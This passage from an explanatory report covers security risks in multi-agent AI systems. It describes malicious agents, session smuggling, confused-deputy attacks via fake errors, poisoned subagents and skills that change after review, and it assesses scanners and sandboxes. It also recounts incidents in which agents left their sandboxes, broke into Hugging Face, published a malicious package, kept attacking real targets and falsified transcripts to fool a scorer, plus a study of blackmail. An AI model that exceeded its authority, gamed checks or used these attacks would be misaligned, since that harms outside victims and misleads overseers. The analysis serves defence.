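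The payments vendor secretly works for the third supplier, which is the most expensive. Its agent reports that it has checked the fees and that a discount makes this supplier the cheapest. It then asks the coding agent to confirm that the billing script will run on the supplier's servers and to send the employee the recommendation. If the payments agent recommended the supplier to the employee directly, anyone who later compared the quotes would know which agent had lied.

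As instructed, the coding agent checks the script, finds that it will run, and recommends the third supplier. When the employee discovers the mistake, the answer is attributed to the coding agent, and the obvious suspect is the third party that trained its model, so the firm might replace an honest agent and keep the malicious one.

The attack can fail if the honest agent recognises the false answer and works out the correct one. In this example, the coding agent can still see the original quotes and might question a discount worth more than $5,000. The payments agent could try to prevent that by changing the quotes in the list of completed work. Laws and colleagues measured these two attacks separately, so their figures don't measure how well the attacks would work together.

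To find the culprit, the firm would need to know what each agent told the next. Laws and colleagues propose a signed record of every handover and an auditor to examine it.

### Hiding instructions in a conversation

The payments agent can also influence an agent that gives it work through its replies. In October 2025, Unit 42 described an attack called agent session smuggling, in which a malicious agent hides instructions to another agent inside an ongoing conversation. The attack uses the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents remember recent messages to hold a coherent conversation.

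In the original version of the invented firm, the coordinator might ask the payments agent to pay a hosting invoice. The payments agent could first ask a few reasonable questions, such as which currency to use or what the contract says, and then ask for the research agent's notes on the other suppliers, supposedly to check for duplicate invoices. The coordinator could answer each request and then receive confirmation of the payment. An employee who saw only the confirmation wouldn't know that the notes had left the firm.

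A malicious agent in a conversation can read each reply and adjust its next message, whereas someone who plants a web page gets one attempt and has to guess how the agent will respond. The malicious agent can also start with harmless requests, which makes the later ones look like part of the same job. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) emphasises that the attack targets other agents instead of people directly.

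Encryption doesn't help here because the malicious agent is a legitimate participant in the conversation. Unit 42's demonstration shows that the protocol allows the attack, but not how often it would succeed against other companies' agents.

### Which systems resist a bad member?

Laws and colleagues say that systems whose agents plan the work together resist malicious members, because no single agent controls the plan. They didn't test this, and they note that the extra discussion makes such systems slower and more expensive.

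*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,356 test cases covering six existing multi-agent systems, each with one bad agent. The attacker corrupts that agent through its inputs, its role instructions or the messages it sends. In hijacking attacks, the attacker wants the system to do something the user didn't ask for, such as contacting a malicious web address. In disruption attacks, the aim is to make the system fail at its task, and in exfiltration attacks, it is to extract secrets.

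The results for programming tasks with GPT-4o-mini show how much the systems differ:

| System | How the agents work together | Tasks solved without an attack | Hijacking succeeds | Disruption succeeds | Exfiltration succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | Role-play, with a critic that communicates in one direction | 14% | 20% | 59% | 26% |
| AgentVerse | A critic and frequent exchanges between agents | 58% | 48% | 46% | 80% |
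| AutoGen | A user role and an assistant role | 51% | 81% | 91% | 78% |
| Self Consistency | The system combines several answers | 53% | 95% | 77% | 80% |
| MetaGPT | Fixed roles in a software production line | 51% | 100% | 89% | 80% |
| LLM Debate | Agents propose and criticise solutions | 54% | 100% | 87% | 80% |

CAMEL looks safest, but it solved only 14% of the tasks even without an attack. An and colleagues point out that it may fail to carry out an attacker's instructions for the same reason that it fails at its normal work. AgentVerse is better evidence that some systems can resist a bad member. It solved the most tasks, and attackers hijacked it about half as often as MetaGPT or LLM Debate, but it was no better at keeping secrets.

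Joint decisions don't always protect a system. Hijacking attacks on LLM Debate, whose agents decide jointly, always succeeded on programming tasks, but succeeded only 17% of the time on mathematics tasks and 25% on science and medicine tasks. An and colleagues suggest that programs are unusually easy to corrupt because they are long and an extra instruction doesn't stand out, and He and colleagues explained their message-tampering results similarly.

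An and colleagues credit the critics in AgentVerse and CAMEL with much of those systems' resistance to attack. The programming results fit this explanation better than the mathematics results, where attackers hijacked AgentVerse 27% of the time, more often than AutoGen (19%) or LLM Debate (17%). The six systems compared also differ in many ways besides whether they have a critic, so the comparison can't isolate the critic's effect.

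Whether an attack succeeds depends on the agents' roles as well as the links between them. In a separate experiment, the team tried one attack on several communication structures and varied the agents' roles within each. In the same structure, the attack worked almost every time with one set of roles and rarely with another. An operator therefore can't assume that a chain or a tree is safe because it did well in someone else's test.

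The team also measured how far a bad agent's influence spreads. They made each agent malicious in turn and calculated a weighted average of the attack success rates:

PVI = Σₐ (Lₐ / ΣL) × ASRₐ

PVI stands for Propagation Vulnerability Index. Lₐ is the smallest number of links between agent a and the final answer, ΣL is the sum of these distances for all agents, and ASRₐ is the attack success rate when agent a is malicious. The index gives more weight to distant agents, so a high score means that even an agent far from the final answer can corrupt it.

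By this measure, CAMEL's one-way critic helped contain the attack, while the frequent exchanges in AgentVerse let harmful content spread despite the critic. An and colleagues also credit MetaGPT's structured messages with limiting the spread. But attackers hijacked all of MetaGPT's programming tasks in the main test, so limiting the spread evidently wasn't enough to protect the result.

A critic can also be the malicious agent. In CAMEL with GPT-4o, the most dangerous agent was the critic for hijacking, the agent that specifies the task for disruption, and the assistant for exfiltration. If the invented firm hired an outside agent to review the others' work, it would gain a check on those agents but give another supplier considerable influence over them.

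Using a more capable model also did not reliably make the systems safer. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest average attack success rate of the three models, below the larger GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In the disruption tests, stronger models did worse. All three models are old, and the team cites cost as the reason for not testing newer ones, so the rates may be out of date. However, Laws and colleagues also found that their stronger model leaked more of its memories.

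### Defences that help with one attack and not another

An and colleagues tried six defences on programming tasks, and several made some attacks more successful. One defence, Sandwich, repeats the user's task to keep the agent focused on it. In MetaGPT, this reduced hijacking from 79% to 10% and disruption from 80% to zero, but exfiltration rose from 60% to 72%. According to the researchers, exfiltration attacks embed their request in the legitimate task, so repeating the task reinforces the attack too.

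Other defences made the system much less useful. AGrail, which uses an agent to run security checks, reduced hijacking in MetaGPT from 79% to 12%, but it also reduced the share of tasks that MetaGPT solved when not under attack from 58% to 7%. G-Safeguard, which cuts links to suspicious agents, reduced hijacking in AutoGen only from 93% to 67%, and the share of tasks solved fell from 58% to 40%.

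The team's own defence, ACI-Sentinel, removes everything from an agent's state after each step except the information needed for the task, without trying to identify malicious messages. In AutoGen, this cut the success rate of hijacking from 93% to 8% and of exfiltration from 54% to 0.2%, with only a small loss of usefulness. Disruption still succeeded 83% of the time, and in AgentVerse its success rate rose from 60% to 74%. A false result can look like information the task needs, so this kind of filter may not remove it.

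The later version of *The Dark Side of LLMs* found that restricting an agent's tools can stop an attack that comes through another agent. The receiving agent had a tool meant only to check whether a network address responded. With all three models tested, it extracted the address from the other agent's message and ignored the malicious command attached to it. Direct requests and planted documents still got malicious commands through the same tool.

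When the researchers swapped in a file-search tool that had an option to run other programs, the protection disappeared and the attack through a fellow agent worked on all three models.

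## How does a rogue agent gain capabilities it was not given?

A list of an agent's permissions shows only what the agent can do directly. The agent may be able to do more by getting other agents and programs to act for it, finding credentials or installing software. For example, a file-search tool that can also run other programs gives an agent more power than the tool's name suggests.

### Adding up an agent's authority

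An agent's *effective authority* is its own permissions plus those of every agent that will act at its request, whether directly or through others. If P(a) is the set of permissions that agent a holds, and R(a) contains a itself and every agent that a can get to act, then:

E(a) = ⋃ P(b), for every agent b in R(a)

In the invented firm, the coordinator gives tasks to the other three agents, which only report back. Suppose an administrator gets tired of waiting for the coordinator to relay small jobs and adds one delegation link, letting the research agent send tasks directly to the coding agent. The link is meant for getting price tables converted.

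| Agent | Own permissions | Effective authority before | Effective authority after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | None beyond assigning tasks | Web, shared documents, code, command line, bank account | Unchanged |
| Research agent | Web, shared documents | Web, shared documents | Web, shared documents, code, command line |
| Coding agent | Code, command line | Code, command line | Unchanged |
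| Payments agent | Bank account, up to a limit | Bank account, up to a limit | Unchanged |

The research agent's permissions are the same as before, so a review of its settings would show nothing new. But it reads strangers' web pages, and it can now get commands run on the firm's computers. If the administrator had linked it to the coordinator instead, it could have reached everything in the table, including the bank account.

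*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) uses "effective authority" to mean nearly the opposite, the intersection of the permissions along a delegation chain. An agent can then use only the permissions that every party in the chain holds. The research and coding agents have no permissions in common, so under this rule the coding agent could do nothing for the research agent until the firm gave the research agent a narrow right to have tables converted.

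Tallam describes how a well-governed system should behave, but says existing authorisation software typically checks only the most recent caller. Such software would let the coding agent's command through because the coding agent is allowed to run it. In a system like that, the union is the better guide to what can happen. It is still only an upper limit on what other agents will do, since the coding agent might refuse some requests.

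### The confused deputy

The "before" column assumes that the coordinator treats the research agent's reports as information and never as requests. Computer security researchers have known for decades that this kind of assumption fails easily.

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save some output to the billing file in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called it a *confused deputy*, meaning a privileged program that a less privileged party causes to misuse its privileges. The compiler had authority from both its owner and its user, and had no way to tell which justified opening that file.

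*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that agents can be confused deputies too. Every agent in the experiments was benign. A user asked the system to look at a web page or file containing a fake error message, which presented running a program as the way to read the content. The agent that opened it couldn't run programs, but it included the "error" in its status report to the coordinating agent. The coordinating agent then assigned the job of running the program to an agent that could.

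The attack exploits the coordinating agent's ability to respond to errors. The agent needs this ability, or it would give up whenever a page failed to load. But it can't easily tell a real error encountered by another agent from a fake one written by an outsider.

The team tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, though CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI models. They used three versions of the fake error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. A malicious web page directed the system to download a program that would have given the attacker remote control of the computer. The program ran 45% to 64% of the time, averaged over models. Three existing prompt-injection templates succeeded 0% to 1% of the time.

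Those averages are approximate. For AutoGen, the rates published for each model give simple means of 67% to 77%, not 58% to 64%. Results also varied a lot with the form of the attack. AutoGen ran the program only about a fifth of the time when the page itself contained the code, and MetaGPT's rate fell from 45% with the web page to 3% with a local file. The difference from prompt injection is also less fundamental than the paper suggests, because the fake error is itself planted text that agents treat as an instruction. The comparison does show that text aimed at how agents coordinate works much better than text written for a single agent.

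When a user asked GPT-4o directly for the harmful action, it refused 72% of the time and never completed the action. But systems built on GPT-4o ran the attacker's program in 58% to 90% of trials with the malicious page. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful code, so the agent that reads files wrote its own version. It included a comment warning against running the code, but a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the coordinating agent, which told it to go ahead.

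The models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But testing each agent separately for refusals wouldn't have predicted these failures, because no agent had to agree to the whole attack.

### What a subagent inherits

Some agents create subagents while they work. The research agent might start one for each hosting supplier, and the operator may never see the settings that each receives.

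*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) studies what happens when the agent that creates subagents is already compromised. The paper mainly uses OpenClaw, the personal assistant whose skill registry attackers had flooded. A new OpenClaw subagent can receive its parent's full context, including chat history and tool settings. By default, it also gets every tool except those for managing sessions, whatever its job is.

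With full copying, a child agent starts with everything in its parent's memory. If every new agent is created this way, an attacker's instruction in the main agent's memory reaches every descendant. Each child keeps its own copy, so a child that is already running may go on following the instruction after the user deletes it from the parent.

The researchers demonstrated four weaknesses on a mostly default installation with command-line access switched on:

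- They told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a user mentioned popcorn. They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. The subagent had received no such instruction, but it read out the file when it saw the word.
- A subagent whose starting prompt had nothing to do with running commands ran a disguised harmful program and set it to start at every login.
- A subagent that reported the price of Bitcoin shut down another subagent that was tracking the price, simply because a message told it to. The two had the same parent, and neither had authority over the other.
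- The main agent recorded a shared file as safe while a subagent was changing it to "compromised", and the record still said "safe" afterwards.

The last demonstration is less convincing than the others. Ordinary software has long had problems with two programs using one file without coordinating, and the test doesn't show the more worrying claim, that a deleted instruction can survive in a child. Cai and colleagues reproduced the weaknesses with models from five other vendors, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, so the weaknesses don't depend on one model, but the study gives no success rates.

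Inheritance helps an attacker who can reach only the subagent, even though the subagent gets no more access than the main agent had. For example, an owner might let a subagent manage a group chat that strangers can join, without realising that it can use the main agent's command line. In two other frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, subagents start from a narrower prompt and can't hold long conversations, which removes some of these attack routes. Cai and colleagues attribute this to missing features rather than deliberate security, so an update that adds those features could also add the weaknesses.

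### Found credentials and new tools

Anyone who holds a credential has its owner's permissions, as the Drift breach showed. In the invented firm, the billing script probably contains a key for a payment service. The coding agent has to read the script to move it, so it can also read the key. The coding agent isn't linked to the payments agent and has no access to money in the table above, but with the key it may be able to charge or refund the firm's customers. A realistic estimate of an agent's authority must include every credential that it, or any agent acting for it, can read.

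Installing software has a similar effect, since it can often give an agent abilities that its list of permissions doesn't mention. A new package or MCP server adds functions that the operator didn't choose, and the agent may be able to make the change permanent. Codex made a permanent change in the Downloads attack when it added an attacker's server to its own settings, as did the OpenClaw subagent that set a program to run at login.

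All these examples so far involve an attacker, or a researcher playing one. In 2026, agents used several of the same routes without any.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

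OpenAI let the agents install software packages through an internal service called Artifactory, which could reach the internet because it had to download packages. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to make it send their requests to the outside world, which made it a confused deputy. They also left notes in it for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that the main message board required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

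Warning signs had begun in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes. In late June, other agents gained administrator control of the package service, helped by a credential that many test runs shared. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the service crashed in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents had found new routes by the next day.

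About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online, checked that they worked and posted them for the other agents. Using these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, the agents ran commands on 41 of its production workers (programs that process datasets), gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after getting into the first worker, they had administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure.

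Through the board, agents gained effective authority to assign work to each other, which no operator had granted. METR estimates that a single agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced to that agent. Any credential or flaw that one agent found became available to all of them.

The agents were trying to pass their tests. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Some tasks were impossible, which ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got the flags. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to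 learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the intrusion couldn't have improved their results.

OpenAI partly blames training. Most of the damage came from an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to collaborate; Redwood Research attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. During the research model's training, complex cheating became more common and earned rewards, and OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messaging grew out of training in authorised teamwork. OpenAI arrived at these explanations after the fact, without controlled experiments. METR's account is also limited, because its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

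### A malicious package without a criminal

The intrusion led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which a Claude model had broken into real companies' systems. Claude was told that it had to capture a flag on another machine and that it had no internet access. The machines were in fact connected to the internet, because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other.

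| Model | What it gained | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs against one company) | Credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Its own code running on 15 outside systems; a security company's credentials, and access to more of that company's infrastructure | Recognised the possibility early, then argued itself back into believing in a simulation |
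| An internal research model (one run) | Access to one company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The Mythos 5 run was a supply-chain attack. In its test environment, the model found instructions telling a fictional company's developers to install a package that didn't exist. It created an email address and an account on the Python registry PyPI, then published a malicious package under the missing package's name. The package stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. Fifteen systems ran it, including a security company's scanner that installed packages to check them for malware.

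No one had given the model permission to publish software, but PyPI lets anyone who opens an account do so. Other systems then installed the package. An operator can't find this kind of authority by reading an agent's settings, because it comes from open internet access and from other organisations' habit of installing public packages.

Anthropic considers the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that view, but the view has some merit. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag, and a realistic test environment contains many things that look real. The explanation is weakest for Opus 4.7, which realised in all four runs that it was attacking a real system. It did not stop in any of them, and in two it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

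### Supply-chain attacks in simulation

Simulations can safely measure how often a model attacks a supply chain. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

OpenAI, however, says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. This and AISI's finding could both be true, because OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation based on its staff's coding tasks, which may offer little reason to attack anything. AISI's finding still matters to anyone deploying the model, because good behaviour on other tasks doesn't reduce the harm an attack does to its victims.

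While AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models, agents took unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Simon Willison, a software developer, found this unsurprising because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous hacking requests. According to his summary, Mythos 5 caused most of the reported incidents. In one, an agent proposed a code change containing a hidden prompt injection to somebody else's project, and a second agent then posed as a reviewer who had checked the code.

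Willison's objection is fair about how surprising the behaviour is, but it doesn't make the behaviour harmless. Many ordinary coding agents also have internet access, and their operators expect them to leave strangers' projects alone.

### Does "insider" fit?

If an insider is a party with legitimate access, the OpenAI agents were insiders at OpenAI, which had put them in its research environment and let them use its package service. They were outsiders at Hugging Face, where they used credentials that belonged to real insiders. The Claude models were also outsiders to the companies they broke into. Whether an agent is an insider depends on whose system it is using, so the same agent can be an insider and an outsider within an hour.

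People often use "rogue" to imply bad intent as well. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. According to later reports, however, one agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Another paused over running code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. METR also found that agents did extensive research into falsifying their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but a security team that relies on those records would have the same problem if the agents were trying to steal something.

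*Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, made the idea of models as insider threats widely known. Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials.

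Critics object that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers supplied a threat, a secret and few alternatives, so the models may have just followed the story the set-up suggested. Anthropic conceded much of this and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. But one of its results counts against this explanation. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was being tested. However, this comparison depends on taking what the model wrote at face value.

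The 2026 incidents answer part of the objection, because they had real victims and no researcher had arranged a temptation. The impossible tasks and Anthropic's open internet connection were both mistakes. But these agents had been told to break into something, with safeguards reduced or removed, which is far from the daily work of a payments agent. They also did not act on the motive that made the 2025 study famous. Anthropic saw no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and METR's agents were trying to get a passing score, not to ensure their own survival. I think the incidents are strong evidence that capable agents will sometimes exceed their authority to finish a task, but they barely change the case for self-interested sabotage.

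For the invented firm, an agent that works around obstacles may be a more practical worry than a plot to replace the research agent. Blocked supplier pages and failing billing scripts are much more common than such plots, and a persistent agent might look for another way to finish its task, perhaps using a key it finds in the shared documents.

The word "insider" also hides the possibility that agents running on the same model share the same tendencies. Employers have a second employee check the first one's work because they generally assume that a dishonest employee is an exception, but at OpenAI hundreds of such agents joined in. The invented firm's coordinator and research agent both run on one laboratory's model. If that model tends to treat a missing permission as an obstacle to get around, the coordinator may not recognize the same behavior in the research agent as a problem.

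## How well does vetting catch malicious components before installation?

A malicious component is easiest to stop before any agent loads it. Vetting means having people or software examine a component before it is admitted to a system, and the problems they can find depend on what they examine.

| Kind of vetting | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a registry | The publisher's identity, the description, the access the component asks for, and often the results of the checks below | Anything that changes after the review |
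| Pattern matching | Suspicious commands, web addresses and code structures in the component's files | Harmful instructions in unfamiliar words; files the scanner skips |
| A language model reading the files | What the instructions and code appear to mean together | Text that nobody gives the model; content the component fetches later |
| A run in a sandbox | What the agent and its programs do with files and the network | Anything that doesn't happen during the test |

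The invented firm can run all of these checks on its price-comparison skill, but not on its rented payments agent. A backdoored model would probably pass them.

Most of the evidence concerns skills. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu et al., 2026) surveyed nine skill scanners. Five only match patterns, one relies on a language model, and three combine both methods. All nine skip some of a skill's contents, which saves money and reduces false alarms.

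### What scanners catch

Ji and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology collected 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub, the OpenClaw registry. After they disguised the skills, each of the eight scanners they tested missed more than 90% of those it had originally flagged.

Scanners can do very well against attackers who don't disguise their malicious components. In a separate test, Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of 622 real malicious skills from the *MalSkillBench* collection in their original form. That figure may overstate how well the scanner works, because a few large campaigns account for most of the ClawHub skills in the collection, and rules are easier to write for campaigns that researchers have already described.

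*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a different benchmark despite its name, produced much worse results. Its hardest test used skills from sources that its own classifier had not seen in training:

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector, fixed rules only | 0% | 0.6% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| A classifier trained on word frequencies | 95.6% | 62.4% |

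One vendor's scanner caught nearly all the malicious skills in one test and almost none in another. The settings may have differed, but the choice of malicious skills probably explains much of the gap, so a detection rate means little without a description of the skills tested.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared the three scanners ClawHub was running with human judgement. Two people with security experience read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and marked those with a definite concern that deserved a person's attention. The language-model scanner flagged 61% of the skills they marked. VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus products, flagged 25%, and a pattern-matching scanner flagged 22%. The reviewers had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

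A "concern" covers more than malice, so many of the missed skills were probably not attacks. All three scanners had also covered more than 60,000 skills, but the researchers could recover the exact files for only 276 and drew their sample from those.

Part of the problem may be how scanners prompt their language models. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) looked for instructions that loosen human oversight of an agent. A model prompted to look for such instructions, rather than to judge whether the skill was malicious, scored 0.65 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The best scanner configuration, with access to the same model, scored 0.36. In most configurations, 23% to 29% of the scanners' flags fell on instructions that tightened oversight, so adding a safeguard to a skill could trigger a flag.

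### Running a skill to see what it does

Ji and colleagues also built SkillDetonate, a sandbox tool that evaluates a skill by what happens when an agent uses it, not by how the skill looks. The tool starts an ordinary coding agent in an isolated environment, gives it the skill, and records the requests that the agent and its programs make to the operating system.

Suppose a skill for comparing suppliers also steals login keys. When the agent opens the file that should contain the keys, SkillDetonate supplies a unique marker in place of the contents, so any later message that contains the marker must have drawn on that file. If a program reads a marked file and then writes a new one, SkillDetonate marks the new file too, even if the program has compressed or encrypted the data.

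SkillDetonate raises an alarm when marked data goes to an outside address that isn't on an approved list, or when the skill causes changes outside approved folders or runs a program from an untrusted source. Some skills write further instructions while they run. The tool has the same agent carry these out, so it also covers instructions that weren't in the files at installation.

The markers mainly reduce false alarms. Without them, the tool still caught 95.8% of synthetic attacks, but it flagged 16% of harmless samples instead of 2%. Many legitimate skills read a sensitive file or contact a website, and the markers show whether anything from the file went to the website.

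In its full configuration, SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of synthetic attacks, averaged over the original skills and two disguised versions of each. It caught 89.3% of the attacks after the researchers disguised them with another team's method. It caught 87.3% of the 622 real malicious skills, again averaged over three versions.

The real-world figure leaves out some difficult cases. Ji and colleagues dropped 81 of the collection's 703 malicious skills, whose harmful effects they couldn't reproduce in their sandbox. If the tool had missed all 81, its detection rate would have been about 77%. A registry can't exclude such skills, so it should probably expect a rate between 77% and the reported figure.

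Most misses happened because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. In other cases, the attacker's server was gone or the skill needed an account that the researchers hadn't set up, and a few runs exceeded the 15-minute limit. A cautious agent is therefore poorly suited to this kind of test, since a skill might pass just because the sandbox agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, ignored an instruction that the firm's own agent would follow.

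Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* notes that an attacker can use prompt injection to steer the agent away from a skill's harmful step during a sandbox test. Ji and colleagues suggest building an agent that carries out every instruction in the sandbox. This would help when an agent refuses a harmful step, but a skill could still wait for a date or a user that the test doesn't include.

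Each run took about 153 seconds, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. That is acceptable for a check done once per skill. Testing all 65,175 skills that ClawHub listed in June 2026 would take one machine about 115 days, but a registry could divide the work among many machines.

### How many of the alarms are false?

A detector with 97% detection and 2% false positives sounds accurate enough to trust without much human help. Whether it is depends on how common malicious components are. If p is the share of components that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged component really is malicious is:

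P(malicious | flagged) = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

The table applies this to 100,000 components, first with 1 in 500 malicious and then with 12% malicious. These shares are close to the lowest and highest in the earlier comparison of skill registries.

| | 1 in 500 is malicious | 12% are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious components | 200 | 12,000 |
| Malicious components flagged (97%) | 194 | 11,640 |
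| Harmless components flagged (2%) | 1,996 | 1,760 |
| Share of flagged components that are malicious | About 9% | About 87% |

At the lower rate, a reviewer has to clear about ten harmless components for every malicious one. Catching the other 3% of attacks would hardly change this ratio, because harmless components far outnumber malicious ones and set off nearly all the alarms.

The 2% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from 3 false alarms in 150 harmless samples, which were apparently 50 skills in three versions each. Even if all 150 samples were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 5.7%. If 1 component in 500 is malicious, between about 3% and 33% of alarms would be correct. A registry would need to test thousands of ordinary skills to know the rate well enough to plan its staffing.

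A buyer and a registry should respond to the same alarm differently. If the invented firm installs 50 skills a year at the lower rate, it can expect about one false alarm a year and one malicious skill a decade, so it can reject anything flagged and choose an alternative. A registry the size of ClawHub in June would have about 1,300 false alarms, and blocking flagged skills automatically would remove that many skills by honest authors.

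Someone therefore has to review the registry's alarms, and registry staff are better placed to do this than users. One careful review can serve everyone who might install the skill, while many users can't read code and would soon learn to ignore warnings that are wrong ten times out of eleven. Holding every flagged skill until someone has reviewed it is more reasonable during a flood of malicious uploads, when 87% of alarms are correct. Many of those uploads may also come from one publisher, so a single decision could resolve dozens of alarms.

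Existing scanners can create a lot of review work. Xiong and Zhang found that at least one of ClawHub's three scanners had flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills they all covered, but all three had flagged only 446. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and only one "malicious". Reviewing the 24,148 flagged skills at ten minutes each would take one person about two years of full-time work.

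In March, *Context Matters* (2026) reported that ClawHub's scanner had flagged up to 41.93% of skills and VirusTotal 36.20%. In Xiong and Zhang's June data, VirusTotal flagged only about 8%. The two studies may have counted differently, but a registry that planned its reviews around either number could have been badly wrong.

Vetting raises so many alarms partly because useful skills need the same access as malicious ones. Xiong and Zhang found signs of at least one sensitive ability in 85.06% of the skills they could read, and 58.08% appeared to run commands. In the library of skills for researchers described in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a scanner reported critical problems in 11 skills, but 8 of them fit a known false alarm in which a skill reads its own access key and contacts its own service.

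### A skill that changed after its review

In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed that an approved skill can become dangerous without anyone editing it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the firm wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Google's Stitch design tool. AIR submitted it to a collection of skills with about 36,000 GitHub stars. The collection accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared under the collection's star count. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated the skill safe.

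The skill's files contained nothing malicious. They directed the agent to an address AIR controlled for setup instructions, and at first that address led to the genuine Stitch documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a real attacker's script could have used whatever access the agent had.

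AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed either claim. AIR used the same report to promote the skill marketplace it was about to launch, so it had a reason to prefer a large number. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the figure but attributes it to AIR, so the wider press coverage adds no independent evidence.

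Other parts of AIR's account have better support. Hoppe traced the submission and its review on GitHub, and found the skill file still available on 23 September, three months after AIR's report. The Hacker News says others have independently shown that scanners don't check linked pages. Three weeks before AIR's report, Trail of Bits bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners built into skills.sh, and concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes a fixed check.

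A better scanner might still have missed AIR's skill. A sandbox run before the swap would have reached Google's genuine documentation, although a strict tool might have flagged the software installation. Hoppe points out that a conscientious author could have written the same instructions for a new and changing product. Only the address was wrong, and to notice that, a reviewer would have had to know where Google keeps its Stitch documentation.

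A buyer could refuse every skill that takes instructions from an outside page, but this would exclude many legitimate ones. The Hacker News advises checking what a skill points to as well as what it contains, and checking again after any change. But AIR changed a page rather than the skill, so a system that rescans only new versions would not have checked again. Regular rescans would shorten exposure, unless the page's owner shows scanners a different page from the one agents receive. Remote MCP servers, such as the one in the Deadbugz case, have the same gap.

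### Safe alone, harmful together

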